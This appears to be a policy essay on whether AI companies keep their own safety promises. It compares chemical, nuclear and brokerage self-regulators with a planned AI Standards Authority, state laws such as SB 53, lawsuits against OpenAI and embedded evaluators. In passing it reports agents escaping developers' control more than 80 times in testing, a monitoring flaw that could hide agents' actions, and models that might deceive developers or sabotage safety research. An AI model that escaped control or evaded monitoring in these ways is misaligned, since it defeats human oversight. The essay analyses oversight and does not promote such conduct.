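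Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used toxic-release reports from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 factories, belonging to some 1,500 companies, and compared each factory's emissions with those of similar-sized factories in the same industry. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

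The slower improvement might reflect which companies joined rather than what the programme did. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

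However, a companion study of industrial accidents by the same researchers found that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, an AI body without sanctions could still help companies reduce risks they already fear for themselves, such as the theft of a model, but it would do less about harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

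Sanctions may also improve the mix of companies that join. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes. Responsible Care attracted relatively polluting companies, while a forestry programme that had expelled members attracted relatively clean ones. This fits the theory, though one forestry programme isn't much evidence.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees studied the institute through interviews and documents in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' fear that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

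The institute sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. In the period Rees describes, chief executives heard one another's grades at a private annual meeting, which embarrassed those who had done badly. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs. Under federal law, if an accident exhausts the owner's insurance, all the other reactor operators must help pay for the damage.

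But peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees calls the regulator the institute's "gorilla in the closet", because operators knew it could step in if they ignored their peers.

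Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Not all of that drop was due to the institute, since the regulator had also become stricter. Both bodies also missed serious problems. In 2002, after years of inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

AI companies would find this model hard to copy. Most nuclear operators of the time were regional monopolies that could share what they had learned without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a frank report on one company's weaknesses could help the other.

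### Brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) shows that competitors can run a body with serious powers. It can demand records from brokers, fine them, and bar them from the industry. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so they can't escape its rules by resigning.

These powers rest on a 1938 statute and on supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

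Even with these powers, FINRA leaves plenty of misconduct in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used FINRA's records on about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another in the industry within a year. But the researchers could measure this only because FINRA makes its records public.

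In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes from financial history that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

### What the stronger bodies had

| Body | Inspection | Punishment | Shared liability | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members assessed themselves | Expulsion, in theory | No | None enforced its codes |
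| Nuclear institute | Visits by outside experts | Bad grades, dearer insurance | Yes, by law | Can close a plant |
| FINRA | Examinations and demands for records | Fines, suspensions and bans | Limited: members fund compensation when a broker fails | Approves rules and reviews punishments |
| Partnership on AI | None known | None known | No | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | None known | None known | No | None |
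| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Not announced | None proposed | None planned |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members now include charities and universities. It publishes voluntary guidance for companies on topics such as releasing large models. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes.

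The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership and concentrates on severe risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The forum describes its work as identifying best practices, advancing research and helping companies and governments share information.

To join the Forum, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum could presumably reject an applicant that didn't meet these conditions, but they give it little leverage over existing members. No published rule seems to let it inspect a member's models or delay a release. The Forum can still be useful, because a company that learns of a new attack from a rival has good reason to fix its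 own model.

### The planned Standards Authority

The Standards Authority began as a proposal for a body closer to FINRA. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. That month the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, said the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

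According to the journalist 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises a report by The Information, officials had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

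The three companies want the Authority to do four things:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, already does some of this, but some members thought it lacked the resources for increasingly complicated tests. Whether the Authority does its own testing may be the most important choice still open, because testing would let it learn about a model's dangers directly. If it only certified auditors, it would depend on what they chose to pass on.

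The group had discussed several people for chief executive or chair: Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so he would help set standards for a company he helps oversee.

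The Authority doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. An unreliable October report said it had, but the three companies don't seem to have announced a launch. The Information reported a target of early 2027 at the latest, so the founders still have time to meet it. In late September, Stan noted that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers.

### Who would have to join

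Rivals worry that the founders will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In comments quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, have a similar fear. A small company might struggle to pay for audits that Google could easily afford.

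The founders' plan partly addresses this objection because the Authority would assess only models above a certain level of capability, so its rules wouldn't apply to most small developers. Meta and many open-model developers weren't expected to be assessed in the first round, though they could face the standards later if their models became capable enough. But the Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models count, so the founders could still set the threshold to suit themselves. Hassabis argued that most of the money would have to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power. FINRA is also funded by its members' fees, but the SEC supervises it.

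Leaving Meta out would create a different problem, because it could benefit from the members' precautions without paying for them. The law requires brokers to join FINRA, but the founders can't make Meta join. Meta prefers each company to take responsibility for its own models, and the White House Accord contains similar language. This approach avoids a cartel, but a careless company can still damage everyone else's reputation.

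According to 李, a person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worry about a risk.

### The antitrust dispute

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, even for the sake of safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a plan to restrict output or innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid.

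Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) on 18 September. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of the other companies publicly agreed. The subscribers object to "collective restraint", not to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The weak point in their case may be that public statements of support aren't necessarily an agreement, though competitors have sometimes used them to reach one.

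Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

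Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said, giving his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Other current and former officials think existing law already allows genuine safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

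The officials' view is more convincing for some of the Authority's planned work than for a slowdown. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, because doing so needn't reveal prices or business plans. Rules for reporting AI incidents look similar. But Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A joint decision to delay models would therefore be much riskier legally than sharing a list of security flaws.

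The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly about standards, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. However, a voluntary accord doesn't stop private citizens from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated slowdowns needed special legal protection.

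Antitrust law could also make it harder for the Authority to punish anyone. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange that had made its members cut off two outside firms without a hearing, partly because no government agency could review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it let exchanges fix commission rates because the SEC supervised them. If the Authority refused to certify a rival's auditor or told its members to shun a careless developer, it could face a similar lawsuit, and without government oversight it would lack the best defence.

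## What makes a company keep to its own safety rules?

Companies are more likely to keep their own safety rules when outsiders can detect and punish violations. Some of the best evidence comes from air pollution regulation. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal scheme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The study tested which conditions made these commitments more likely to improve compliance.

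Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Regulators probably concentrate on troublesome facilities, which would make close scrutiny look less effective than it is.

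These results aren't encouraging for the promises AI companies made in late 2026. Companies made several of them after serious incidents, while politicians were threatening new laws. AI companies also face no equivalent of the environmental inspector who can visit a factory.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A law can make a company follow a framework that the company wrote voluntarily. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it, and the state can fine those that don't. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

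| Law | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | May a company weaken its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same revenue threshold | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably |
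| Illinois's SB 315, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | The same as California | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only if the weaker version still meets the Act's requirements |

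California and Illinois define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A revenue threshold limits the safety framework requirement to the biggest companies.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, such as capability thresholds, security and the risks of internal use, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. A company can therefore raise a threshold, publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, and then comply with the weaker rule.

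California's law gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework, but doesn't settle which version binds the company in the meantime. Suppose a framework requires two safety tests before a release. The company cuts this to one on 1 March, releases a model after a single test on 10 March, and publishes the change on 30 March. The company could argue that it met the deadline and followed the framework in force. California could reply that the published version still bound the company on 10 March. The second reading fits the law's purpose better.

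The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for one violation of SB 53, while a 3% fine under the European rules would be $600 million. California lawmakers cut the SB 53 maximum from $10 million during negotiations, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's original limits were $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, ten times the final limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

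New York may gain more from having a specialised regulator than from its fines. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office will also receive the companies' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A permanent staff that reads every company's reports could notice a weakened promise that an attorney general with many other duties might miss. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans in late 2025 to build some of this expertise himself by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, 2025, *California Continues To Lead On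 AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*).

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents.

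The Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its framework and whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to carry it out. The audit could answer this question, which outsiders have struggled with at every company. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A company can be fined for failing to get an audit or to follow its framework, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and only the attorney general can bring a case (Latham & Watkins, 2026). But the auditor cannot delay a model, and a company with an undemanding framework could easily pass.

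The EU relies less on companies' voluntary promises. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, explain any changes to it, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they must still comply with the Act. If a company weakened its framework too far, the Commission could find the company in breach of the Act, even if it followed the new version perfectly.

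### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have added these safeguards before the release.

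OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it.

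OpenAI's reply depends on what its framework means and how good its tests are. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world's rankings for completing tasks independently. That doesn't prove the new model had crossed OpenAI's line, but it makes the negative finding less reassuring.

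OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Under the law, a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and tells the truth about it.

Bonta's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. No fine or court ruling on the allegation seems to have followed, so nobody has established whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. So a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised, as well as whether it had interpreted the promise honestly.

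The case also shows that making frameworks legally binding gives company lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A regulator that could demand clearer wording would help, but California's law doesn't give anyone this power.

### Suing over misleading promises

California sued OpenAI nine months later, but its two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on much older law. Bonta, who had also negotiated the memorandum protecting the Safety and Security Committee's veto, filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging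 Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive.

The lawsuit could affect OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53 would. The penalty in the lawsuit is only $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and is asking a judge to order changes to how it develops and tests models. Unlike a fine, such an order could delay a training run or a test.

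During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. These weren't 80 separate cyberattacks, and OpenAI reported them itself. Still, a state official with subpoena power is much more likely to get such a number than a journalist is.

OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If other companies have the same problem, that's a good reason to investigate them too, but OpenAI could still have misled people. The allegations were unproven when California filed its complaint, and a case like this can take years.

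In August, attorneys general from other states had raised similar concerns in a letter, complaining that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

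The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive business practices nationwide. It is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. AI Central reports that the commission also planned to compel testimony from METR, which had investigated several of the incidents. Compelled testimony could reveal facts that METR had agreed not to publish, and could make companies more reluctant to share such facts with evaluators.

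The US Federal Trade Commission often imposes its strongest sanction only after a second offence. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. If an AI company accepted an order to follow specified safety procedures, breaking them could be very expensive.

All these cases are easier to bring against a company that promised a lot. A company that never claims to isolate its tests can't easily mislead anyone about whether they are isolated, although its conduct may still be unfair or a public nuisance. Deception law alone can therefore encourage companies to promise less.

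### Telling investors the truth

Anthropic has had more to lose from a false statement about safety since it went public in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements outside the prospectus, they usually must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

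A court might not hold a company to its general promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court whose territory includes California rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The court treated the code as a statement of aspirations rather than a claim that everyone obeyed it. Anthropic could similarly defend a statement that it takes safety seriously, but it would have more trouble defending a false claim that it had tested a particular model.

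Securities law protects investors from hidden risks. If a company tells investors plainly that it may release a model before fully understanding the dangers, it has probably met its duty to them, even if the model harms other people.

### Employees who report a broken rule

Employees are often the first to know when a company ignores its safety framework, and an attorney general can't punish the company without finding out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Ignoring the company's own framework violates the law, so an employee who sees a promised test skipped can report it to the attorney general.

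SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, and not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It therefore probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, which he says led OpenAI to dismiss him.

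If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other employees when deciding whether to do so. These rules give fairly strong protection to the people they cover.

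Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They have to update the employee every month and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This means directors don't depend entirely on management's briefings, but a quarterly schedule is too slow for a dispute in the week before a launch. Illinois has similar rules and also lets employees use a state hotline, while New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

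The laws also rely on companies to report incidents, but California defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is killed or injured. Deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it might not have qualified.

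### Assessors inside OpenAI

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They could give outsiders information without an employee having to take such a risk. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would accept them, and the company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms in the table come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

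| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
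| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI promised assessors "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on their task, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models. This lets them investigate problems that someone testing a finished product could not see.

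But they have less access than an ordinary employee. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators by "telling you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

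Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If the relevant logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what the claim was.

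OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its report. No independent person seems to be responsible for settling disputes about what is confidential, so Apollo's main leverage is to complain publicly or stop working with OpenAI.

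These terms are still better than those of a pilot last summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. They found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, and they hadn't verified its claim that it had fixed the flaws.

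The announced terms don't let any assessor delay a training run or a release. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it hopes to learn how test results affect release decisions. Mowshowitz still thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for starting the programme voluntarily.

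Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators before Altman did. OpenAI's experience suggests that the value of Anthropic's pledge will depend on details such as whom the evaluators can talk to and what they can publish. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy usefully lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, whereas OpenAI chose its four assessors and negotiated their terms itself.

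### Which checks have consequences

| Check | Information it supplies | Sanction | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | Frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Fines | No |
| Lawsuits and inquiries over deception or public danger | Documents and testimony that officials can compel | Penalties and court orders | Yes, if a judge orders it |
| Securities law | Disclosures to investors | Damages and penalties | No |
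| Whistleblowers | Reports from people who saw the problem | None of their own | No |
| Embedded assessors | Technical findings, after redactions | Bad publicity | No |
| EU AI Act | Documents and access to models | Fines and market restrictions | Yes, within the EU |

State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission can obtain information and impose sanctions or ask a court for them, but they usually learn about a problem after it has happened. Whistleblowers and embedded assessors may notice a problem early enough to make a difference, but they need someone else to act on what they find.

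The law makes it easier for employees to report violations than for outside assessors. Under California's SB 53, an employee on OpenAI's safety staff who sees the company ignoring its framework can tell the state's attorney general and is protected from retaliation. Apollo's researchers work for a separate organisation, and legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it. If an Apollo researcher reported the same thing, OpenAI could probably end Apollo's access without breaking that law.
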